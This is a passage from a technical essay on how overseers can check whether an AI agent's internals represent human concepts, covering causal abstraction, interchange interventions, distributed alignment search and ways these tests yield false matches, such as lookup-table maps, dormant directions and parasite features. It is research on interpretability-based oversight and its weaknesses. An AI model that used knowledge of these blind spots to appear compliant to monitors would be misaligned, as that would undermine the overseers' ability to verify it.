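0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − γ) = 1,

a hundred times the error in one step.

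*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) applies this theory to human concepts. Each concept is a yes-or-no question about the raw state, such as whether the paddle in a video game is above the middle. One component of the agent answers these questions, and a second chooses an action from the answers alone. A set of concepts is therefore a state abstraction, because it groups together states that have the same answers.

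Let ε be the largest difference between two states in the same group in the long-run value of any action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Using a 2016 theorem by Abel and two co-authors, Raman and colleagues show that an agent restricted to these concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best unrestricted agent. Because ε compares long-run values, it may already contain many accumulated one-step errors. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000ε. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 100 in total, so the bound is empty once ε reaches 0.005. The reward error of 0.01 per step in the example above could produce an ε of 1, which is 200 times too large. The actual loss may be much smaller, but this theorem would not show it.

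### Choosing concepts by their effect on reward

Raman and colleagues use the bound to decide which concepts an agent needs. For example, an agent might be in a ring of four states, where states 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step and states 2 and 4 give none. It can stay or move to a neighbouring state. If its only concept is "even", it can stay on odd states and leave even ones, which is optimal. If its only concept is "divisible by 3", it can't distinguish state 1, where it should stay, from states 2 and 4, where it should move. With γ = 0.9, the average total reward is 9.5 with the first concept and about 9.1 with the second.

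The Decision-Relevant Selection algorithm chooses a limited number of concepts from a longer list, aiming to avoid grouping states whose actions have different long-run values. It was tested in five simulated environments, using a quarter of the available concepts. When it was always given correct answers about these concepts, it beat three simpler selection methods in four environments. Its reward exceeded the next-best method's by 159% in balancing a pole, 44% in dosing insulin, 28% in a maze with a locked door and 5% in a boxing game. It did poorly in the fifth environment, Pong.

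The results show that concept selection matters, but the theory does not fully cover the algorithm tested. Raman and colleagues prove that one version of the algorithm finds the set of concepts with the smallest ε. In the experiments, they dropped one of that version's constraints as too pessimistic and changed a setting that the proof relies on. The bound on lost reward still applies to the selected concepts, but the proof no longer guarantees that they have the smallest ε.

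They also prove that high accuracy in answering the questions is not enough if an adversary can choose where the errors fall, because a few wrong answers can put the two most different states into the same group. When errors are random, accuracy helps a great deal. In the pole-balancing task, three concepts with 95% accuracy allowed a score of 77 out of 100, while 85% accuracy limited the score to 43.

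The more serious problem for an overseer is that "decision-relevant" means relevant to reward, so the algorithm may drop any concept that doesn't affect reward. If a storeroom agent is rewarded only for keeping cooling costs low, "spoiled" is irrelevant to its decisions. "Permission" is likewise irrelevant to an agent whose reward is the same with or without it. An overseer who wants to state rules in these words has to add them to the list by hand or make the reward depend on them. Otherwise, the selected concepts may be poorly suited to telling the agent what not to do, even though they are good for explaining how it earns its reward.

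### The best action at each level

An overseer may also use a high-level model to decide which action to order. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies this in causal bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses one of several interventions and receives a reward. The paper proves that even an exact abstraction can rank actions incorrectly.

In one of their examples, the low-level reward is 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The high-level model represents both 1 and 1.1 as 0, and 1.2 as 1.

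| Action | Chance of 1 | Chance of 1.1 | Chance of 1.2 | Mean reward, low level | Mean reward, high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.115 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.100 | 0.45 |

The high-level model correctly predicts each action's chance of the top reward, so its interventional error is zero. But it ranks the second action higher, even though the first has the higher mean reward at the low level. Merging the rewards 1 and 1.1 hides the fact that the first action seldom gives the lowest reward. A rule that prohibits actions with less than a 30% chance of the top reward would work perfectly here, but one that requires the best action would not.

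Zennaro and colleagues therefore measure a second quantity, the reward discrepancy, or how far translation into high-level terms shifts the distribution of rewards. An action's mean reward can differ between the levels by at most the sum of the interventional error and the reward discrepancy. If this sum is less than half the gap between the best and second-best low-level actions, the best action stays the best. In the example, half the gap is 0.0075 and the reward discrepancy is about 0.83, so the condition fails.

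When the high-level model is less accurate, the overseer can still use it to shortlist actions. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove that the best low-level action always corresponds to a high-level action whose mean reward falls short of the highest by at most twice that sum. Their method discards all actions below this threshold using a high-level model that takes little compute to run, then tests the remaining actions in the detailed model. In the example above, it would keep both actions.

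Dyer and colleagues tried the method on simulated epidemics, where the agent had to choose which community to lock down. With a low enough threshold, the method lost less reward than searching the detailed model alone. This was an easy case because the best action was the same at both levels, so a shortlist of one would have been enough. In harder cases the overseer needs to know how large the two errors are, which they acknowledge may be unknown.

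## Locating a human concept inside a neural network

The storeroom agent that follows the corridor thermometer appears to obey the rule until the corridor and the room differ in temperature, and by then the goods may have spoiled. An overseer who wants the rule to hold in new conditions therefore needs to know what the agent's commands depend on. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that which computation a system carries out is best studied together with how it generalises.

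Researchers can study this question by experimenting directly on a neural network. The network computes in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change these numbers with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

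### Why a probe is not enough

A natural first step is to record the agent's activations on many days, together with the true room temperature H, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict H from the activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about H. But Muratore and Mathis (2026) stress in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that a probe shows only that a property is present, not that the network uses it.

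In the storeroom, a probe for H could succeed by detecting a by-product that no command depends on, or by using neurons that encode only the corridor reading.

### Swapping part of a computation

We have to intervene on the network to find out what it uses. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the source. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activations.

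*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits. Suppose we think the network adds the first two digits, holds their sum in certain neurons, and then adds the third. To test this, we run it on 1 + 2 + 3 but give those neurons the activations they have on 4 + 5 + 6. If we are right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

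A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs. For example, the answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm checks whether the two objects in each pair are the same, then compares the results.

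Here is a small hand-built network for the task, simplified from one in the paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard. The objects x₁ to x₄ are 0s and 1s, and the first layer has four neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The values h₁ and h₂ are both 0 exactly when the two items in the first pair are the same, and h₃ and h₄ are both 0 exactly when the two items in the second pair are the same. The remaining layers output "alike" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄.

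| Run | Input | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Not alike |
| Source | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Not alike |
| Base, with h₃ and h₄ from the source | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Alike |

The algorithm predicts the same result. It combines "first pair same" from the base with "second pair same" from the source and outputs "alike". Neither input produces this answer on its own, so the network can't have just repeated its output for one of them. If we had guessed the wrong neurons, such as h₂ and h₃, the swap would have left the output at "not alike" and counted against our guess.

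*Causal Abstraction* contains a larger hand-built network that handles three shapes. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to swap the neurons for either comparison and 531,441 ways to swap those for both at once. Geiger and colleagues provide code confirming that the network and the algorithm agree every time. These swaps cover all the relevant interventions, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network in the exact sense defined earlier.

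Perfect agreement is too much to expect with real language. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". One network, based on the early language model BERT, got 88% of the test examples right. The other, an LSTM, which is an older design, got 46%. The correct labels come from an algorithm that works out the relation phrase by phrase. To test whether the networks did the same, the researchers took 1,000 examples and ran all one million swaps for each kind of phrase and each candidate location. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap agreed with the algorithm. BERT had a set of significant size for almost every kind of phrase, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller.

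In the same study, probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location the researchers considered in BERT, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer in the expected way.

### Concepts that share neurons

In the hand-built networks, each comparison has its own neurons. Trained networks are usually less tidy, and a concept often corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. Researchers call this a linear encoding. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how it can hide a concept from someone who swaps single neurons. Their example is a network that outputs "true" only if two inputs are both 1:

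- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing the first input from 0 to 1 should make the output "true". But if we swap only h₁, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". The network has a separate representation of the first input, but this swap misses it because it is spread across h₁ and h₂. Apart from rounding, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁. If we swap this combination and keep the one that equals x₂, the sum becomes 1.88 and the output is "true".

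Nobody could find such combinations by hand in a large network. Distributed alignment search, the method introduced in the 2023 paper, learns them:

1. Choose a high-level algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number of directions k.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and run the algorithm to find the output that each swap should produce.
3. Rotate the layer's activations, swap the first k rotated coordinates, rotate back, and let the network finish.
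4. Adjust the rotation in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's, without changing the network itself.

In symbols, if P keeps only the part of an activation vector that lies along the chosen directions, each swap produces

h_new = P·h_source + (1 − P)·h_base.

The rotation is one example of an alignment map φ, which can in principle be any invertible re-description of the activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version in which a learned invertible map gives each high-level variable its own coordinates and reserves the rest for irrelevant activity. The original method requires the user to guess k, but the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with the rotation.

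The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. It is best measured on pairs not used to learn the rotation, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does.

### Results on hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it made no errors, then looked for the two comparisons inside it. The table gives the accuracy for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight directions for each comparison, next to the results for matches that use whole neurons. Chance accuracy is about 0.5.

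| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whole neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Search through groups of whole neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

A single direction per comparison already gave a score of 0.88 in the first layer. Scores in later layers were near chance, probably because the network has combined the comparisons by then. These numbers are slightly inflated, since each learned score is the best of three runs and the researchers measured it on the training pairs.

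Other algorithms also solve the task, such as one that remembers the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. The search found little sign of this algorithm, with scores of at most 0.55. The researchers also tried to find a part of the "first pair same" representation that identifies the first object, but this failed, with a score of about 0.5. The network seems to represent sameness itself, not just the objects needed to work it out.

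A second experiment had a different result. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a match for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second, with an accuracy of 1.00. But a further rotation split this variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with a score of 0.98. The network had stored the two words, and later layers still had to work out the relation between them. This matters to an overseer because a network that represents "above the limit" may apply it to new limits, whereas one that stores a temperature and a limit separately may have learned only which familiar combinations to avoid.

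To check the method, the researchers ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. It never did better than chance in small networks, but it did in networks with far more neurons than inputs, even though they contained no learned concept.

### What a score allows an overseer to conclude

If testers have tried every possible swap for every variable, as in the example with three shapes, an accuracy of 100% establishes an exact abstraction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) treats a perfect score as showing that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models, but this holds only if the test included every swap. For most trained networks, testers have to use a sample. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) makes the more careful claim that a high score supports the match on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction. If 1,000 randomly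 drawn pairs all agree, we can also be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of pairs drawn in the same way would fail.

An accuracy of 70% is much harder to interpret. When there are two equally likely answers, a useless swap agrees about half the time, so a score of 70% could mean that the match held for 40% of pairs and the rest agreed only at the rate expected by chance. The match could also be perfect for some kinds of input and absent for others. The overseer might then be able to rely on the concept for the first kind, but would first have to identify those inputs, as the 2021 study does by searching for fully consistent sets. By itself, a score of 70% shows little more than that the chosen activations are related to the concept.

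The score is also an average, unlike the worst-case abstraction error. If the distance between two outcomes is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't, the average error is 1 minus the accuracy. The worst-case error is 1 if even one swap fails, whether the score is 99.9% or 60%. Geiger and colleagues define accuracy as an expected value over a probability distribution of interventions, which the testers choose. If pairs are up to k times as common in use as in the test, failures can be up to k times as common too, by the same bound as for intervention distributions. A score of 98% therefore guarantees nothing once k reaches 50. Unusual weather could easily make some inputs 50 times as common, and so could a user who looks for inputs on which the agent fails.

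Even a perfect score can mislead if the inputs are poorly chosen. Suppose the corridor and the room are equally warm on every test day, and we swap the values along the directions that carry the corridor reading from a 10 °C day into a 6 °C day. The commands change exactly as an algorithm based on room temperature predicts, so the overseer wrongly concludes that these directions represent H. To expose the mistake, we need a source day when the room is at 10 °C and the corridor is at 6 °C. An ordinary test of the agent on such a day would also expose it, but the swap also indicates which activations the commands depend on, and therefore what to monitor.

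Finally, Muratore and Mathis observe that the score uses only the algorithm's output after a swap. Two algorithms that make the same predictions for every swap in the test get the same score, even if they work differently internally.

### Results on language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, applies distributed alignment search to language models that are small by today's standards. One task is two-digit addition, where the concept is "carry the one". If we run the model on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, which has none, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The table also covers the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and facts about a city. It shows interchange intervention accuracies in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

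| Concept | Learned directions | Learned choice of neurons | All neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, questions about colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer, easy science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 47 (72) |
| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 53 (62) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 47 (53) |
| A city's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 47 (57) |
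| Carry the one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

Learned directions do best throughout the table. This isn't surprising, because only this method uses the algorithm to build its features. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way of splitting activations into features without the algorithm, do no better than single neurons.

The position of the answer is easy to find, but the carry in addition is not. In a second model, Gemma-2, the results for the carry were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no variable for the carry, or may encode it in a way that no set of directions captures. The first possibility is more troubling for people who write rules, because it would mean that a model can add correctly without representing a concept every schoolchild learns.

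Later work supports the second possibility for some concepts but not for the carry. In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, one team passed the rotated activations through a simple non-linear function. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that this raised the average score in Llama from 58 to 70 for a city's country and from 75 to 84 for its continent. The score for the carry was 53, no better than before. They warn that a flexible enough map may itself learn the concept instead of finding it in the network. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into regions without using the algorithm. It scored 86 for the continent, 64 for the language and 59 for the country using only the centres of the regions. This suggests that some concepts depend on where an activation lies in the space, and not only on its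 position along one direction.

The benchmark leaves out every input that the model gets wrong, which makes the scores easier to interpret but excludes the cases that often interest an overseer most. Muratore and Mathis offer a way to include them. The investigator lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, for instance "choose the option in the position that the model chose for the source", without having to write a complete algorithm. The method then takes the expected answer from the model's own behaviour, whether or not it is correct. On the benchmark, it performed about as well as distributed alignment search with the same amount of data. On science questions, it followed the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than directions learned from the correct answers did. A version also trained for control could set the variable directly, without a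 source input, and produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases.

The search is also becoming faster. Chang and colleagues first compare the effects of swaps at many locations with those the algorithm predicts, then learn a rotation only at the most promising locations. On multiple-choice questions, this took about a twentieth as long as a full search and was nearly as accurate.

### Building the concept in

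If a network might not contain the overseer's concept, engineers can try to put it there. In interchange intervention training, they choose in advance which neurons should hold the concept, then change the network's weights until swapping those neurons' values between inputs has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search has essentially the same objective, but it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the location instead.

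Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, use a variant of this to train one network, the copy, to respond to swaps in the same way as another network, which stays fixed. At each step they swap a random 20% of the neurons in both networks and penalise the copy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. In their worked example, the probabilities after a swap are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 for the fixed network and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for the copy, which gives a penalty of 0.036 (in base-10 logarithms). In most of their comparisons, a copy trained to match under swaps and to have similar weights imitated the original better than one trained only to give the same outputs.

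For the storeroom, engineers could reserve a few neurons for "room temperature". They would choose a base day when the room and the corridor are both at 6 °C, and a source day when the room is at 10 °C but the corridor is still at 6 °C. If they replace the reserved neurons' values from the base day with those from the source day, the agent should issue the commands for a room at 10 °C. If the commands depend on the corridor reading, they won't change, and the penalty will push the weights away from that solution. But if the two temperatures agree on every training day, the network can store the corridor reading in the reserved neurons without any penalty, and the overseer will mistake it for the room temperature.

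## False matches between concepts and network states

Even with well-chosen test days, an overseer can find a concept in a network that doesn't use it, because the search itself may introduce the concept. Distributed alignment search adjusts an alignment map until swaps have the predicted effects, and a more flexible map can produce these effects with less help from the network's own use of the concept. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that an unrestricted map can produce them even if the network doesn't use the concept at all.

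### A match for any algorithm

If the alignment map φ may be any invertible re-description of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. Every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts, even if testers swap several variables at once. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
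2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, in an order that respects the order of computation, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
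5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption about different activations almost certainly holds for transformers, the design behind most language models, when their weights are still random and one ignores rounding. Some language models may be unable to produce a few words in their vocabulary, which would violate the assumption about outputs, but this seems rare.

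The case of a single layer and an algorithm with one variable shows why the theorem is true. We number the inputs and let φ map the activations for input n to the code (n, n). Each coordinate alone identifies the input, and therefore the value of the algorithm's variable. Replacing the first coordinate of base n with that of a different source m gives (m, n). No input produces this code, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The code identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm outputs when its variable comes from m and everything else from n. Some activations make the network give that output, and we define φ so that its inverse maps (m, n) to them. The full proof repeats this step layer by layer and shows that there are always enough unused activations.

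For example, suppose the task is hierarchical equality, the base is (A, B, C, D) and the source is (A, A, B, C). An algorithm that compares each pair takes "first pair same" from the source and "second pair different" from the base, so it predicts "no". A rival algorithm that remembers only the first object takes A from the source. The base also begins with A, so the swap changes nothing and the rival predicts "yes". We can match the first algorithm by letting the mixed code stand for activations that produce "no", or match the rival by choosing activations that produce "yes". The network is the same in both cases. Only φ differs, and it amounts to a lookup table of the right answers.

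### Matches in untrained networks

Nobody could write out such a table for a large network, so the theorem might have had no practical importance. Sutter and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds maps that do something similar. They compared whole neurons, rotations, and non-linear maps built from a reversible neural network, which can also recover its input from its output.

They began with a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, accuracy for the two comparisons dropped sharply in the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found in 2023. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the rotation results alone don't show that the comparisons have disappeared by the third layer. More worryingly, the most complex maps scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

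In practice, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map for the algorithm that remembers the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, since the network's activations seem to identify the first object.

In the second task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Only the two larger models learn the task. The other two have 31 and 70 million parameters.

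With random weights, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly. After training, the small models still matched it, but less closely. Sutter and colleagues think the end of training may confine these models' activations to a few directions, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

A network can match an algorithm for a task it fails at, even though the theorem assumes the network succeeds, because the accuracy score counts only outputs after a swap. φ can translate a swapped code into activations that give the right answer even if the untouched network would get it wrong. Checking the network's answers without a swap would expose this kind of false match.

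The Pythia model with 410 million parameters started to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before the model was trained. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

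Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only rotations, we may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way, but if we allow any mapping, we will find a match for whatever concept we look for. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

### When does a system implement an algorithm?

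Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a version of this problem. They argued that, on a naive account of computation, practically any physical system implements any computation. Suppose a program passes through states 1, 2 and 3. If we use "1" for whatever state a crate of potatoes is in at noon, "2" for its state a minute later and "3" for its state a minute after that, then on the naive account the crate has run the program.

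An obvious objection is that these labels cover only what actually happened, whereas a computer would also have responded correctly to a different input. The philosopher David Chalmers added that separate parts of the system must correspond to separate parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. Causal abstraction states much the same requirement precisely. But the theorem shows that this requirement is too weak if φ can divide the system into parts as freely as we labelled the states of the crate. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

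Their own account defines implementation as abstraction under translation. We first translate the system into new variables, using a translation from some permitted class, and then group these variables. The system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated system. The permitted class determines how strict this definition is.

They illustrate the issue with a circuit for hierarchical equality that has two internal variables. D₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair are the same and 0 if not. D₂ computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. The output copies D₂, and nothing depends on D₁. We can define a new variable B that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. When the circuit runs normally, B is 1 exactly if the objects in the second pair are the same, and the output is 1 exactly if D₁ = B. In terms of D₁ and B, the circuit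 therefore compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, which is the textbook algorithm. But to carry out the intervention "first pair same" under this description, we have to set D₁ to 1 and also rewrite the equation for D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair.

Most people would say that this circuit doesn't use the first comparison. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accept that it implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, for which they place no limit on translations. They accept this because the translation gives perfect control, meaning that each corresponding intervention produces the result the algorithm predicts.

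They also think a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training. A translation is unlikely to help with this if its variables are unrelated to how the system works. This is a reason to limit translations, for instance to linear ones, but they expect the right limits to vary between kinds of systems and tasks.

The minimal sense of implementation is not enough for an overseer, because a rule has to hold while the agent runs by itself, when nobody is rewriting the equation for D₂. The demand for explanatory value is much closer to what an overseer needs, but it doesn't yet determine which translations to permit. To apply it, the overseer would already have to know whether a variable is native to the agent's own workings, which is what the overseer was trying to find out.

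### Matches on new inputs

One can at least test whether a match makes correct predictions about new inputs. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely new names in the test data. The match with the random network disappeared, while for the trained network the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation reasonably well. The map for the random network seems to have relied on particular names, as a lookup table would.

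Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which concepts found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would perform well on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unusual currency. This is some evidence that genuine matches generalise, unlike the worst false ones.

It is hard to know how new the inputs have to be. Testing on new sentences did not expose the random network, but testing on new names did. An overseer who tests a storeroom agent on new days, but in the same building with the same sensors, could be running the weaker test without realising it. Later work shows that a match can also be false even when it generalises to new inputs.

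### Several algorithms in one network

Even if a network solves its task, several algorithms may match it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, showed this and also found that one algorithm can match several different parts of the same network. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because the evidence doesn't single out one explanation.

This matters when an overseer wants to act on one particular variable. Suppose a robot may start a machine if it has permission and either the room is empty or the safety guard is closed. One algorithm checks "permission" and "empty or closed", and requires both to be true. Another checks "permission and empty" and "permission and closed", and requires at least one to be true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but only the first has a separate permission variable that the overseer could use to withdraw permission.

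Sutter and colleagues ran an experiment with the same logical structure, but each of the three conditions was whether a pair of objects matched. They used interchange intervention training to build one algorithm or the other into a network, so they knew which algorithm it used. The table gives approximate accuracies at the layer where they put the variables.

| Algorithm built in | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Non-linear map |
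|---|---|---|---|
| Two combined checks | Two combined checks | 1.00 | near 1 |
| Two combined checks | Separate check | 0.75 | near 1 |
| Separate check | Separate check | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate check | Two combined checks | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The rotations favoured the right algorithm both times, whereas the non-linear maps barely distinguished the two. This supports using linear maps, but the researchers had assigned each variable to its own neurons, which should make it easy for a rotation to find. The result doesn't show that rotations would favour the right algorithm in a network trained without those assignments.

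### Dormant pathways

Rotations can't hold a lookup table, but they can still produce false matches. For example, suppose a simple version of the corridor agent has three neurons. Neuron n₁ holds the room temperature but doesn't affect any command. Neuron n₂ is 0 every day, but changing it would change the command. Neuron n₃ holds the corridor temperature. The agent sends the cooler the number n₃ + 2n₂, and a higher number means more cooling. The overseer wants this number to equal the room temperature.

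A tester looks for "room temperature" along the direction halfway between n₁ and n₂. Swapping along this direction replaces the sum n₁ + n₂ with its value from the source and leaves the difference n₁ − n₂ unchanged.

| Run | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: room 6 °C, corridor 6 °C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Source: room 10 °C, corridor 6 °C | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Base, with the sum n₁ + n₂ from the source | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
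| Base, with both n₁ and n₂ from the source | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

After the swap, the agent sends exactly the command for a room at 10 °C. This happens for every source day, as long as the room and the corridor are equally warm on the base day. The tester rightly used a source day on which the two temperatures differ, to avoid mistaking one reading for the other. But when nobody intervenes, the agent's commands never depend on the room temperature. An ordinary run on the source day shows this, because the agent sends 6 instead of 10.

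Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) call this pattern an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. One direction, like n₁ here, distinguishes the inputs but has no connection to the output. A second, dormant direction doesn't vary with the input but would affect the output if it did. Swapping along a direction between the two carries information from the disconnected direction into the dormant one. The last row of the table contains a warning sign, since swapping the whole of n₁ and n₂ has no effect while swapping one direction within them does.

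Makelov and colleagues produced the illusion in language models on two tasks, deciding who receives the object and recalling facts, and they argue that it should be common. They also show a case on the first task in which swaps along a direction succeed, and they don't conclude that the method is useless.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the technical definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it would reject good matches along with bad ones. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its maps.

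They also argue that a layer may represent a concept along a direction that only partly affects the next layer. Suppose n₁ and n₃ both held the room temperature and the command depended only on n₃. The direction halfway between n₁ and n₃ would then represent room temperature well, even though its n₁ part has no effect. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't make a match false. But the match in the table is still false, whether or not we call it an illusion, because the agent ignores the room temperature in ordinary use.

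The match is also suspicious because n₂ = 2 occurs only when someone intervenes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such activations divergent. Some are harmless because the difference has no effect on later layers, while others trigger behaviour the network would not otherwise show. The proof that any algorithm matches any network depends entirely on divergent activations, since it translates every mixed code into activations that no input produces. An overseer could therefore compare the activations after a swap with those from ordinary runs, and be wary of a match that takes the network far outside its normal range. However, some false matches stay much closer to that range.

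### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a grammatical rule that no English speaker follows. The rule gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". Suppose a language model has good English, and a direction in one of its layers influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we then add a neuron to this layer that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and connect it to nothing later in the network. The model behaves exactly as before.

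A tester can still find the absurd rule in it by searching along a direction halfway between the new gender neuron and the verb direction. When the base is about a man and the source is about a woman, the difference in the gender neuron shifts the activations along the verb direction, and the model writes "are". Real models already have directions that distinguish gender, so they don't need an extra neuron for this.

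A parasite feature is a match of this kind. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some concept, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the model does not connect the two. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The verb direction is active whenever the model handles a plural subject, so a swap can produce activations that the model normally reaches from other inputs. Looking for divergent activations might therefore reveal little.

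Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite under three conditions. The two classes of input must lie more than some distance a on either side of zero along the discriminative direction. Activations more than b from zero along the steering direction must give one output on the positive side and the other on the negative side. Finally, the directions must not be parallel, and

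gap / spread > (max + b) / 2a.

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any normal activation and either steering threshold, b or −b. "Spread" is the largest difference between two members of the same class along the discriminative direction, and "max" is the largest distance of any normal activation from zero along the steering direction.

The inequality is easiest to see when the directions are perpendicular. The map then takes the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a factor λ, and adds the result along the steering direction. If source and base belong to different classes, the added amount must reach the far threshold from any starting point, so λ must exceed (max + b) / 2a. If they belong to the same class, it must not cross a threshold, so λ must be less than gap / spread. A λ that meets both conditions exists when the inequality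 holds.

For example, let a = 1, b = 2, max = 1, gap = 1 and spread = 0.2. Any λ between 1.5 and 5 works. With λ = 2, a swap between classes moves the activations by more than 4, which is enough to take even an activation of −1 above 2. A swap within a class moves them by at most 0.4, which is too little to matter.

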